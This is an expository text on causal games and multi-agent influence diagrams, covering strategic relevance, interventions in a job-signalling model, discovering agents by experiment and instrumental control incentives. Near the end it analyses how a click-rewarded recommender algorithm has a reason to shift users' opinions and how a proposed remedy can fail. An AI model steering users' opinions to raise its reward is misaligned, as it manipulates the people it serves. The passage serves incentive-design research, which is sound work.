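The test finds every case of relevance, but it can also report relevance where there is none. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that an open path guarantees only that *some* choice of probabilities, utilities and policies makes one policy relevant to the other. For example, if patch A had 10 units of food, the prey would get at least 6 there and at most 1 in B, so they would choose A whatever the predator did. The predator's policy would then be irrelevant to them, although the graph would be the same. No test based only on the graph can do better, since the same graph also fits games in which the predator's policy matters.

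Hammond and colleagues extend the test to nodes that no agent controls, which helps explain the odd effect of the extra food. A node for the function behind the prey's utility, which includes the food in A, has an arrow directly to the prey's utility, so it is relevant to the prey's policy. Any path from this node to the predator's utility passes through the prey's utility, which is a collider that the predator doesn't observe. The food is therefore irrelevant to the predator once the prey's policy is fixed. It affects the predator only through the prey's incentives. Extra food draws the prey to A until the predator searches there often enough to cancel the advantage. Relevance, like the interaction matrix in the predator-prey equations, covers only direct dependence, and the equilibrium combines these dependencies around the loop.

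A *relevance graph* has a node for each decision and an arrow from each policy to the policies it is relevant to. (Koller and Milch's 2001 paper draws these arrows the other way round.) In the patch game the arrows form a loop, so the two policies have to be worked out together. The relevance graph for Alice and Bob has no loop, so Bob's best policy can be found first, then Alice's policy on the patio, and finally her policy on the poison.

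### When one robot watches the other

Hammond and colleagues describe two robots in a warehouse. Robot one fulfils orders and moves either quickly or slowly. Robot two keeps the warehouse tidy. It sees how robot one moves and then decides whether to patrol. On patrol it repairs anything broken, but it may also get in robot one's way.

Robot one gets 5 for completing an order quickly and 2 for completing it slowly, and loses 3 if it breaks something. It breaks something a third of the time when it works quickly and never when it works slowly. If robot two patrols, the patrol obstructs robot one half the time, and robot one then gets 0. Robot two gets 6 if everything ends up in good repair and loses 1 if it patrols.

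If robot one is quick and there is no patrol, its expected utility is 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4, and robot two's is 6 × 2/3 = 4. A patrol halves robot one's expected utility to 2 and gives robot two 6 − 1 = 5 for certain. The same calculation for a slow robot one gives the rest of the table, which lists robot one's utility first.

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot one is quick** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
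| **Robot one is slow** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

The main change from the patch game's diagram is an information arrow from robot one's decision to robot two's. The arrow makes robot one's policy irrelevant to robot two, because every path from that policy passes through robot one's speed, which robot two has already seen. Robot two does better by patrolling when it sees robot one move quickly (5 instead of 4) and by not patrolling when it sees robot one move slowly (6 instead of 5), however often robot one does either. Robot two's policy is still relevant to robot one, which has to predict how robot two will respond to its speed.

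In one Nash equilibrium of this game, robot two always patrols, whatever it sees, and robot one moves quickly. Robot one can't gain by slowing down, because it would get 1 instead of 2. Robot two can't gain by changing its policy either, because patrolling is its best response to a quick robot. But robot one's choice depends on the belief that robot two would patrol even if robot one were slow, when patrolling would give robot two a utility of 5 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a *non-credible threat*, a plan that the agent would have no reason to carry out. Here the threat even harms robot two, which would be better off if robot one were slow and robot two didn't patrol.

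To exclude such threats, game theorists look at *subgames*, parts of a game that can be solved separately. One subgame here is robot two's decision after it sees robot one move slowly. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of policies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In this game, it requires robot two to patrol when robot one is quick and not when it is slow. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so it may choose either. If robot two occasionally makes mistakes, being quick is slightly better for robot one, because its utility would rise from 2 to 4 if robot two forgot to patrol after a quick delivery, but fall only from 2 to 1 if robot two patrolled needlessly after a slow one.

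Robot one may therefore be quick and robot two may patrol in either kind of equilibrium, and the records would look the same. The difference appears when someone forces robot one to go slowly while both robots keep their policies. If robot two's policy is to always patrol, its action stays the same and its utility stays at 5, so robot one has no influence on either. If its policy is to patrol only after a quick delivery, it stops patrolling and its utility rises to 6. The diagram has the same information arrow in both cases, but robot two's action depends on robot one's speed only under the second policy.

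This example also shows that strategic relevance assumes agents choose well in every situation, including those they don't expect to encounter. If they only had to do well on average, as in a Nash equilibrium, robot one's policy would matter to robot two, because it determines which situations robot two will face. Always patrolling, for example, is a best response to a robot that is always quick, but not to one that is sometimes slow. For agents who merely play best responses, Hammond and colleagues therefore give a separate graphical test, which finds additional dependencies.

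### Diagrams and game trees

The traditional way to draw a game with several moves is a *game tree*. It starts at a single point, branches at every decision and chance event, and lists the agents' utilities at each ending. If an agent can't tell two points in the tree apart, a dotted line joins them into an *information set*. Hammond and colleagues show how to convert between game trees and influence diagrams without changing the Nash equilibria. The two are equally valid descriptions of a game, but they differ in size and in what can be read from them.

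An influence diagram can be far smaller than the game tree for the same problem. Koller and Milch imagine a road being built from north to south past plots of land with different owners. When the road reaches a plot, its owner decides what to build, knowing how suitable the land is and what stands on the two nearest plots to the north. The owner's payoff also depends on the neighbours to the south and across the road. The diagram has one chance node and one decision node per owner, and no decision has more than three parents. If every variable has three possible values, the tree has 6,561 endings for 4 owners and about 3 × 10³² for 34. Koller and Milch solved the game with 34 owners in about an hour and twenty minutes by working through the relevance graph from the southern end, one pair of facing plots at a time.

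Hammond and colleagues found a similar advantage in a game in which pairs of agents try to match or mismatch coins. With nine agents, they found an equilibrium about a thousand times faster using the diagram than using the tree. Both games suit the method because they break up into small parts. If a game has no proper subgames in either form, solving it takes about as long with the diagram as with the tree.

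A diagram also shows structure that a tree represents only through its utilities. Suppose the predator in the patch game becomes harmless and eats only what the prey leave behind, but still gains from finding them. The arrow from the predator's patch to the prey's utility disappears, and so does the loop in the relevance graph. The prey choose A because it has more food, and the predator follows. The tree keeps its shape and its information set, and only the utilities change. The tree has no smaller subgame, because a subgame of a tree can't cut through an information set, but in the diagram the prey's decision is a subgame of its own. With more subgames, subgame perfection can exclude more non-credible threats.

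Game trees are better than influence diagrams when the path taken determines which later moves are possible. Suppose two agents take turns to stop or continue, and the game ends at the first stop or after ten turns. The tree has only eleven endings, but the diagram has ten decision nodes, each of which needs a value even if the game ended long before. A simple table of either agent's utility needs 1,024 entries, most of which include moves after the end of the game. Modellers can avoid such a table by writing the utility function as a small tree inside the diagram.

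Trees can also handle a varying order of moves. If the wind determines whether the predator smells where the prey have gone or the prey smell where the predator has gone, a tree can branch on the wind first and then order the moves accordingly. A diagram with one decision node per animal would need information arrows in both directions, creating a cycle, which influence diagrams don't allow. A diagram could instead use separate decision nodes for each wind direction, but half of them would go unused in every round. Trees also have a longer history in game theory, and Hammond and colleagues recommend them for the more unusual equilibrium concepts.

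Diagrams have a clearer advantage over trees for causal questions. Intervening on a variable in a tree means changing the probabilities at every point where the variable takes its value. Robot two's decision appears at two points in the warehouse tree, and the modeller has to know that both represent the same variable. An intervention in a tree can also depend only on earlier moves. If the tree for the patch game puts the predator's move first, it cannot represent an intervention that sends the predator wherever the prey have gone, even though the moves are simultaneous. In the diagram, this intervention adds an arrow from the prey's patch to the predator's.

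Counterfactuals are harder still, because two game trees with identical probabilities can give different answers to the same counterfactual question. Hammond and colleagues show how to fix this by moving all randomness to the top of the tree, much as a structural causal model puts it in the noise terms. But a tree still doesn't show which policies depend on which others, so when agents learn of a change before choosing their policies, an analyst with only a tree generally has to solve the whole game again. With a relevance graph, the analyst can keep any policy that the change can't affect.

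## Changing an action and changing a policy

Forcing robot one to go slowly in the warehouse changed its action but neither robot's policy. When the deterrer publicly committed to following through, the adversary learned of this in time and switched from attacking to refraining. *Causality and Game Theory* (Smithline, 2025) describes causal models as a way to work out what would happen under an intervention, and game theory as a way to find outcomes that are stable when decision-makers anticipate each other. Analyzing the deterrer's commitment requires both, because the commitment changes the game and the adversary responds to the new one. Hammond and colleagues represent changes to actions and changes to policies on a single graph by giving each policy its own node.

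### Policies as nodes

In a *mechanised game*, each variable of a causal game has an extra parent, its *mechanism*, which holds the rule that determines the variable's value. The mechanism of a chance node is its table of probabilities, such as the 30% chance of rain. The mechanism of a utility node is its table of payoffs, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. Arrows between mechanisms all end at policies, since nobody chooses the probabilities or payoffs in view of anything else. An arrow from a mechanism to a policy means that the mechanism is strategically relevant to that policy. Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, as they do between the two policies in the patch game, but arrows between ordinary variables can't. Mechanism nodes can also help identify which parts of a system are agents.

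A policy has a *rationality relation* instead of an equation. The relation lists the policies that the agent might adopt for each setting of the mechanisms that matter to it. The list can include several policies, because they may be equally good for the agent, but it can't be empty. If every agent's relation lists its best responses, the combinations of policies that satisfy all the relations are the Nash equilibria. A modeller who thinks that an agent copies its neighbour, or never makes non-credible threats, can use a different relation.

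### Before or after the agents choose

A *post-policy intervention* is a change made after the policies are fixed, so no agent revises its policy in response. An analyst calculates its effect by solving the original game and then changing it. A *pre-policy intervention* is a change that the agents know about before they choose their policies, so the analyst changes the game before solving it.

On the mechanised graph, a post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable, and its effects spread only to other ordinary variables. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism, and its effects can also spread along the arrows into other agents' policies. As Fox points out, the difference depends on what the agents know, not on the order of play. For example, a rule that a firm adopted last year and kept secret is post-policy for everyone outside the firm, while a rule announced today that takes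 effect next year is pre-policy.

With a single agent that remembers what it has seen, randomising the agent's action has the same effect as replacing its policy with a random one. With several agents, the two changes can have very different effects, as the next example shows.

### The job market

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their framework with a version of the economist Michael Spence's model of education as a signal. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm uses an automated system to decide whether to offer the worker a job. The system's input includes whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is lazy. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility. University lowers a hard-working worker's utility by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and teaches nothing that the firm values. The table lists the worker's utility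 first.

| | Firm offers a job | Firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-working, no degree** | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **Hard-working, degree** | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| **Lazy, no degree** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lazy, degree** | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |

The mechanised graph has these arrows into the two policies:

worker's policy ← firm's policy, worker's payoffs, share of hard-working people

firm's policy ← worker's policy, firm's payoffs, share of hard-working people

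The share of hard-working people matters even to a worker who already knows their own temperament, because a best response only has to do well on average. If everyone were hard-working, a policy could prescribe anything for lazy workers and still be a best response.

If an applicant is hard-working with probability μ, the firm's expected payoff is 3μ − 2(1 − μ) from hiring and −μ from rejecting. Hiring is better when μ is above 1/3, and the firm is indifferent at exactly 1/3.

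A policy that sorts workers perfectly can't be part of an equilibrium. If only hard-working people went to university, the firm would hire all graduates and nobody else, so lazy people would go too, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. The Nash equilibria fall into three families.

1. **No one attends.** Applicants without a degree are hard-working half the time, so the firm hires them and the worker gets 5. Graduates never appear, so the firm loses nothing whatever it plans to do with them. It may hire them with any probability q from 0 to 1. A worker who deviated and went to university would get at most 4.
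2. **Half of the hard-working attend.** No lazy worker goes. Among applicants without a degree, one third are then hard-working, so the firm is indifferent and can randomise. It hires every graduate and 80% of the others. A hard-working person gets 4 either way (5 − 1 with a degree, 0.8 × 5 without), and a lazy one gets 4 by staying away instead of 3. The worker's expected utility is 4.
3. **Everyone attends.** The firm hires all graduates. It plans to hire applicants without a degree with probability q, which can't be more than 0.6, or lazy people would stop attending. The worker gets 4 if hard-working and 3 if lazy, for an average of 3.5.

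The firm's expected utility is 0.5 in all three families. Degrees carry some information in the second family, but the firm gains nothing from it on average.

### Observing, forcing and announcing

Suppose we observe that the worker went to university. This rules out the first family of equilibria, in which nobody goes. The worker's expected utility is 4 in the second family, where only hard-working people go, and 3.5 in the third.

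Now suppose that someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge. This is a post-policy intervention, so the firm treats the worker like any other graduate. The worker attends whether lazy or hard-working, so the average cost of attending is 1.5. In the second and third families, the firm hires all graduates, and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average.

In the first family, the firm hires a graduate with probability q, so the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 1.5. Because q can take any value from 0 to 1, the answer can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues report only the two endpoints, as does Fox. The values in between are just as valid, because each belongs to an equilibrium of the game.

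For a pre-policy intervention, suppose that a lottery assigns university places to half of all workers regardless of temperament, and that the firm knows this before it sets its policy. A degree is then no evidence of temperament. Each applicant is hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm hires them all. The worker gets 5 minus half of the average cost, which is 5 − 3/4 = 17/4. This answer is unique because applicants of both kinds now appear and the firm strictly prefers to hire them.

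However, the lottery is public and sends only half of the workers to university, unlike the secret intervention. To separate the effects of these two differences, the table adds a secret lottery and an announced rule that everyone must attend. Each entry is the worker's expected utility, and the columns are the equilibria that the agents would otherwise have played.

| | No one attends | Half of the hard-working attend | Everyone attends |
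|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| **Observed to attend** | never happens | 4 | 3.5 |
| **Forced to attend, secretly** | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Forced to attend, announced** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Lottery, secret** | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 |
| **Lottery, announced** | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Announcing the lottery never hurts the worker in this game and usually helps, by as much as 2.5. When the lottery is secret, the firm may reject people for having or lacking a degree, even though they did not choose whether to get one.

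Observing a policy also differs from imposing one. The worker does not freely adopt the lottery as a policy in any equilibrium, so conditioning on observing that choice gives no answer. Imposing the same policy gives 4.25.

The equilibrium can determine whether a degree helps or harms the worker. The comparison is between a worker secretly forced to attend and one secretly forced to stay away. In the first family, attending leaves the worker worse off by between 1.5 and 6.5. In the second, it leaves the worker worse off by 0.5, although it raises the chance of a job from 80% to 100%. In the third, it leaves the worker better off by between 0.5 and 3.5. The payoffs and the graph are the same in all three families, but attending has a different effect because the firm has a different policy.

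### If the worker had gone

Suppose the worker did not go to university, and we want to know what their expected utility would have been if they had. The intervention is post-policy, so the firm's policy does not change, and Pearl's three steps apply within each equilibrium.

The observation rules out the family in which everyone attends. In the family in which no one attends, it gives no information about temperament. The worker would have paid 1.5 on average and found a job with probability q, so the average payoff could again be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. In the remaining family, a person without a degree is lazy with probability 2/3. The average cost of attending is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, and since the firm hires every graduate, the worker's average payoff would have been 5 − 5/3, or about 3.33.

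The complete answer is therefore the range from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, and Fox repeats it. That figure is correct only if no one attends and the firm would still have hired every graduate. In the second family, it would be correct only if half of the people without a degree were hard-working, but only a third are.

A second counterfactual in the same works is what a worker whose policy is never to attend would get if the policy were always to attend and the firm knew this. A graduate would then be hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm would hire graduates. The worker would get 3.5, which is the value printed in those works.

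Counterfactuals also need an assumption about how agents randomise. Fox treats an agent's random choice in each situation as independent of its choices in all other situations, and of what it would have done under another policy. The assumption doesn't affect the question about the worker, because we have observed nothing about the firm's choice. It would matter if we knew that the firm had rejected an applicant it had an 80% chance of hiring, and asked whether it would have hired the same person under a slightly more generous policy.

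### When only some agents know

Many interventions are visible to some agents and hidden from others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to these cases and shows that any intervention can be built from four basic ones: replacing how an ordinary variable gets its value, replacing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable. Each agent responds to the changes it can see.

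Suppose the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker rises from 2 to 5. By the same calculation as before, the firm now wants to hire only people whose probability of being hard-working is above 5/9.

If nobody notices the change, both policies stay the same. The worker still gets 5, 4 or 3.5, and only the firm loses. If the firm notices but the worker doesn't, the worker keeps the policy from the old equilibrium and the firm plays a best response to it. If no one attends university under the old policy, applicants are hard-working only half the time, so the firm rejects them all and the worker gets 0. If everyone attends, the firm also rejects them all, but they have already paid for university and get −1.5. If half of the hard-working attend, the firm hires only the graduates, and the worker gets 1 on average.

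If both know, the game has new equilibria. In some, nobody goes to university and the firm hires nobody, so the worker gets 0. In another, all hard-working people and 80% of lazy ones attend, and the firm hires 40% of graduates and no one else. Hard-working people then get 1 and lazy people 0, for an average of 0.5. So a worker who would otherwise have attended in any case does better by learning of the change, but a worker in the second family may do worse.

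In the general procedure, the analyst works in stages, solving the game as it looks to the agents who don't see the next change, fixing those agents' policies, then making the change and solving again for the rest. Pre-policy and post-policy interventions are the special cases in which everyone or no one, respectively, sees the change. Both sides can also have secrets, as in Fox's example of a worker with another job offer and a firm with an undisclosed hiring quota.

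The same device can represent a false belief. If a firm still thinks half of all workers are hard-working when the share has fallen to a fifth, the modeller can treat the firm as having missed an intervention on that share. But under this procedure, an agent who misses a change doesn't suspect it, and expects the others to behave as if nothing had happened. If workers merely suspect that the firm's costs have risen, the modeller has to add a chance node for those costs, which only the firm observes, and decide what probability the workers assign to a rise.

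### Interventions that redesign the game

An intervention can also change what agents can observe. Suppose a law prevents the firm from seeing degrees, and everyone knows this. Removing the arrow from education to the firm's decision also removes the arrow from the worker's policy to the firm's policy, because the firm no longer has any use for knowing who attends university. The firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university, so the worker gets 5 and the firm still gets 0.5. This is better than the lottery, and there is now one equilibrium outcome instead of three families of equilibria.

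The result depends on the numbers. If only a fifth of workers were hard-working, a firm that couldn't see degrees would hire nobody. Mishra and colleagues use graphs to look for changes of this kind, an approach they call causal mechanism design. They also use causal games to calculate the effects of taxes and rewards.

Their framework also covers commitment, which is a pre-policy intervention an agent makes on its own policy. Suppose the firm publicly commits to hiring every graduate and slightly more than 60% of applicants without a degree. Not attending then gives a person an expected utility slightly above 3. Hard-working people prefer to attend, which gives them 4, and lazy people prefer not to, because attending would give them exactly 3. The firm's expected utility is close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 in any equilibrium without commitment.

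The commitment has to be binding, because once only hard-working people go to university, every applicant without a degree is lazy, and the firm would rather hire none of them. It also has to be public, because the benefit comes entirely from the workers' response. If the firm adopted the same policy in secret while no one was going to university, it would reject nearly 40% of applicants whom it would have done better to hire, and its expected utility would be about 0.1.

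### A ban on higher prices for renewing customers

Fox lists economic policy among the applications of causal games. A rule about home insurance shows why it matters in economic policy whether agents can adapt. Insurers in the UK attracted new customers with low prices and charged them more when they renewed, until the country's financial regulator banned the practice in 2022. Customers could avoid the higher price by switching insurers, but switching takes time and effort.

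If insurers kept their prices for new customers unchanged, a ban on charging renewing customers more could only lower renewal prices. But the ban is a pre-policy intervention, so insurers set their introductory prices knowing that they can't raise them later, which makes low introductory prices less attractive. If they charge new customers more in response, people who switch every year pay more than before, and renewing customers save less than they would if new-customer prices stayed the same. Making it easier to switch would tend to lower prices, because customers could more easily leave an insurer that charged too much.

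A causal game would have to simplify this market by fixing the set of agents, so that no new insurer enters because of the ban, and by limiting the options each agent can choose from. A modeller who looks for Nash equilibria also assumes that agents respond optimally to the rules. That assumption is a serious one for insurance, because many customers overpay by renewing without checking the price. Adding a switching cost can make such a customer stay, but this represents inattention as a calculated decision. Such a model is more useful for showing which responses could make a price rule backfire than for predicting exact prices.

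### Several equilibria, several answers

A range from −1.5 to 3.5 is little help in judging whether forcing a person into university would harm them, but reporting a single number would hide an assumption about which equilibrium the agents play.

A set of answers can still support firm conclusions. In every equilibrium, a worker secretly forced to attend gets at most 3.5 and does no better than without the intervention. Fox suggests stating what holds in all equilibria or in at least one, and giving upper and lower bounds. An analyst with a view on which equilibria are likely can also assign them probabilities and average the answers, though the result then depends partly on that view.

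Observation can also narrow the set. If the firm's records contain even one graduate who attended by choice, the agents are not in an equilibrium where no one attends. That leaves the second and third families, which both give exactly 3.5 for forced attendance. The records alone couldn't show this effect, because the graduates in them chose to attend, but they rule out enough equilibria for the model to calculate it.

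### Agents who make mistakes

People and machines often fail to play best responses, and are especially unlikely to play exact ones in large games. Fox proves that finding a Nash equilibrium in a multi-agent influence diagram is computationally hard in general. But the framework doesn't require perfect rationality. A rationality relation can describe an agent who settles for a good enough policy, or one who chooses better options more often but doesn't always choose the best.

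Allowing for mistakes can even make the answers more precise. Suppose workers occasionally attend university by mistake where no one attends on purpose, and that mistakes are rarer when they reduce a worker's payoff more. Attending reduces hard-working people's payoffs less, so they make this mistake more often, and more than half of the few graduates are hard-working. The firm then has a reason to hire graduates, and q is no longer arbitrary. If mistakes are rare, forced attendance gives about 3.5 in all three families.

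However, the answer depends on the kind of mistake. If lazy people were more than twice as likely to end up at university by accident, the firm would reject graduates, and forced attendance would give −1.5. A modeller who wants to replace perfect rationality with something more realistic therefore needs evidence about the mistakes these particular agents make. Without it, the rationality relation is one more assumption on which the causal answers depend.

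### What stays fixed in a counterfactual

In a post-policy counterfactual, all policies stay as they were. It is less clear how to handle an imagined change that the agents would have known about in advance, because they might have chosen different policies from the ones we have learned something about.

Fox describes two principles. Under the *simplicity principle*, the analyst solves the changed game from the beginning and ignores which equilibrium the agents actually played. Under the *closest possible world principle*, the analyst keeps every policy that the change gives no reason to revise.

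The warehouse robots show the difference. When robot two patrols only after seeing robot one move quickly, robot one gets 2 at either speed, so it may choose either. Suppose it went slowly, and we want to know whether it would still have done so if both robots had known beforehand that good repair was worth 7 to robot two instead of 6. Robot two's best policy is the same with either number, since it would still patrol after a quick delivery (getting 6 instead of about 4.67) and not after a slow one (getting 7 instead of 6), so nothing that matters to robot one has changed. Robot one would still have gone slowly under the closest possible world principle, but it might have chosen either speed under the simplicity principle, because both are rational in the changed game.

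The second principle agrees better with the ordinary meaning of the question, since it doesn't discard evidence without a reason. It takes more work, because the analyst has to follow the change through the relevance graph one group of interdependent policies at a time and check whether each group's rational choices stay the same. Neither principle determines what happens when the change affects a group of policies with several equilibria. The agents might move to the new equilibrium most similar to the old one, or to a quite different one, and predicting which requires an account of how agents come to play an equilibrium.

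### Agents who forget

All of these calculations require at least one set of policies that satisfies the rationality relations. There may be none when agents have poor memories. Suppose a camper sends a tent to one of two sites and later sends a stove to one of them, having forgotten where the tent went. A rival searches one site. The camper wins only if the tent and stove are at the same site and the rival searches the other.

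If the camper always uses the same site, the rival will search it, so the camper needs to be unpredictable. But randomising separately for the tent and the stove risks sending them to different sites. Whatever the rival's policy, the camper does best by sending both items to one site for certain. The rival's best response is then to search that site, which gives the camper a reason to switch. No pair of policies is stable, so a causal question about this game would have an empty set of answers.

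Fox restores an equilibrium by allowing *mixed policies*, in which an agent randomises once at the beginning and then follows the resulting plan. The camper tosses a coin, writes down the site and uses it for both items. This wins half the time. The model also applies to teams whose members share a goal but can't communicate. A plan they agree on before separating coordinates their actions, just as the written note coordinates the camper's two choices.

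Another reply is to let a mediator give the agents private recommendations. These form a *correlated equilibrium* if every agent does best by following them. In a variant of the job market with different payoffs, Fox has a mediator tell only hard-working people which choice about university to make that day. The firm hires those whose choice matches the one the mediator gave. Lazy people can only guess, so a match is good evidence of hard work. The worker's expected utility is 3.5 and the firm's is 6.5, compared with 0 and 6 when the mediator makes recommendations before the worker's temperament is known.

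Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also a correlated equilibrium, so this reply guarantees that causal questions have at least one answer but can increase the number of answers. It also brings back the problem of the robots in the rain, because the mediator is a confounder. An analyst who leaves the mediator out of the graph may mistake a shared instruction for an effect of one agent on another.

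## Which parts of a system are agents, and whom they have reason to influence

Modellers usually decide in advance which parts of a system are agents. This is easy for firms and job applicants, but harder for a thermostat or an AI system made of several trained components. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it will probably change its prices if it learns its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe completely, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

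A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually shape a policy, are similar. The policy usually stays fixed after training, even if its actions start to have different effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent.

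### A mouse on the ice

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

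An experimenter can now change where the cheese tends to be, how the ice behaves, or both. The table shows the mouse's chance of getting the cheese.

| | Mouse goes left | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Original set-up** | 30% | 70% |
| **Cheese on the right with probability 0.1** | 70% | 30% |
| **Mouse slips with probability 0.75** | 70% | 30% |
| **Both changes** | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese will go left if we make either change alone and right if we make both. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do just as well in the original set-up, but it would also roll right in the other three.

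The mouse has to know about each change, for example from many trials under the new conditions, so these changes are pre-policy interventions. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese for one trial, even a very clever mouse would still go right.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese either, which confirms that it had been responding because its choice could help it get the cheese.

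### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues use these experiments in an algorithm that draws an influence diagram. The algorithm works on a mechanised graph, in which each variable has an extra node for the rule that determines its value.

1. Take two nodes, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
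2. For each arrow from one rule to another, check whether the response survives when the first rule's variable no longer affects anything else, and whether it disappears when the second rule's variable no longer affects anything else. Mark the arrow if both are true. In the example, only the arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's policy passes.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a marked arrow leads into its rule, and as a utility if a marked arrow leads out of it.
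4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if marked arrows connect them.

The algorithm provably gives the correct diagram under five assumptions. Agents must play a subgame perfect equilibrium after every intervention, and they must always break ties in the same way. Only policies may respond to other rules in the way that step 2 detects. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way, which is realistic in a software simulation but rarely outside one. Finally, each agent's decisions must affect its own utilities, and no two agents may share a utility. This last condition excludes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a robot pursue the same goal, so the algorithm would label them as a single agent.

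An agent's adaptation can also reveal its environment. Suppose an agent wins by guessing how a biased coin lands, and it guesses heads. An experimenter then replaces the toss with a certain tails in a growing share of rounds. The agent knows the share but not which rounds are replaced, and it switches to tails when the share passes 2/7. Heads and tails must be equally likely at that point, so the coin lands heads in 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 70% of real tosses. Building on this idea, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) show in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* that one agent that adapts perfectly to every change is enough to recover the causal model of an environment and work out the other agents' best policies. Their method requires knowing the agent's utility function and its best policy under every change, so the result shows what behaviour can reveal in principle.

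### The choice of variables

The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues accept this objection and give an example. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If only the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If only correctness is left out, the blueprint is still a decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

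Kenton and colleagues regard all three diagrams as reasonable ways to frame the same situation. In all three, someone has adapted a design to a purpose. But the last diagram represents a means as an end. It implies that the designer would want this kind of thermometer even if it gave wrong readings, so the choice of diagram matters to a modeller who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions.

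The choice of interventions also matters. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the mouse still does better by going right, so the experimenter sees no adaptation. Failure to find an agent may therefore mean only that the changes were too small or that the agent could not learn of them. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use variables that someone could clearly measure and set, and to avoid variables whose values logically exclude each other.

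### Influence and the reason to exert it

An agent can influence another without having any reason to. On the narrow pavement, robot A slows down robot B behind it, but A gains nothing from B's delay. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define when an agent does have such a reason. Their definition covers one agent with one decision, and it separates the effect of the decision on some variable X from all its other effects. Imagine that X responds as if the agent had chosen d, while everything else responds to its actual choice. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, this would change its expected utility:

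E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In the mouse example, X is the mouse's position and d is going left. The mouse's expected utility is 0.7, but it would be 0.3 if its position were what it would have been had the mouse gone left, so the mouse has an incentive to control its position. If the mouse also leaves tracks in the snow that have no effect on the cheese, it influences the tracks but has no incentive to control them.

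The incentive is possible only if the graph has a path along the arrows from the decision to X and on to the agent's utility. When there is such a path, the incentive exists for some choice of probabilities and utilities, though not necessarily for the actual ones.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to an algorithm that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

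The algorithm can affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, so it may have a reason to do so, for instance if people with stronger emotions click more predictably. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the algorithm can't change the past, so it has no control incentive on them. A proposed remedy is to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward.

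Kenton and colleagues found that this remedy can fail if the developers train the model on data from past users, because the predicted clicks then reflect how posts changed those users' opinions. A change in how people react to posts would change the predictions, and so the algorithm's policy. Training the model this way doesn't change the ordinary diagram, but it adds an arrow to the mechanised graph from the rule for opinions to the rule for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if no rule other than a policy depends on another rule.

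### Several agents

The test still works among several agents if the other agents' policies are fixed, because fixed policies are ordinary mechanisms. Suppose robot two in the warehouse patrols only after seeing robot one move quickly. There is then a path from robot one's speed through the patrol to its utility. When robot one is quick, it gets 2, but it would get 4 if robot two responded as if robot one had been slow. Robot one therefore has a reason to influence robot two's action.

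If the other agents can adapt their policies, the test can miss an agent's reason to influence another. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose a red or blue shirt without seeing the other's choice. Ben wants to match Ann, and Ann wants Ben to wear red.

Ann's shirt → Ben's utility ← Ben's shirt → Ann's utility

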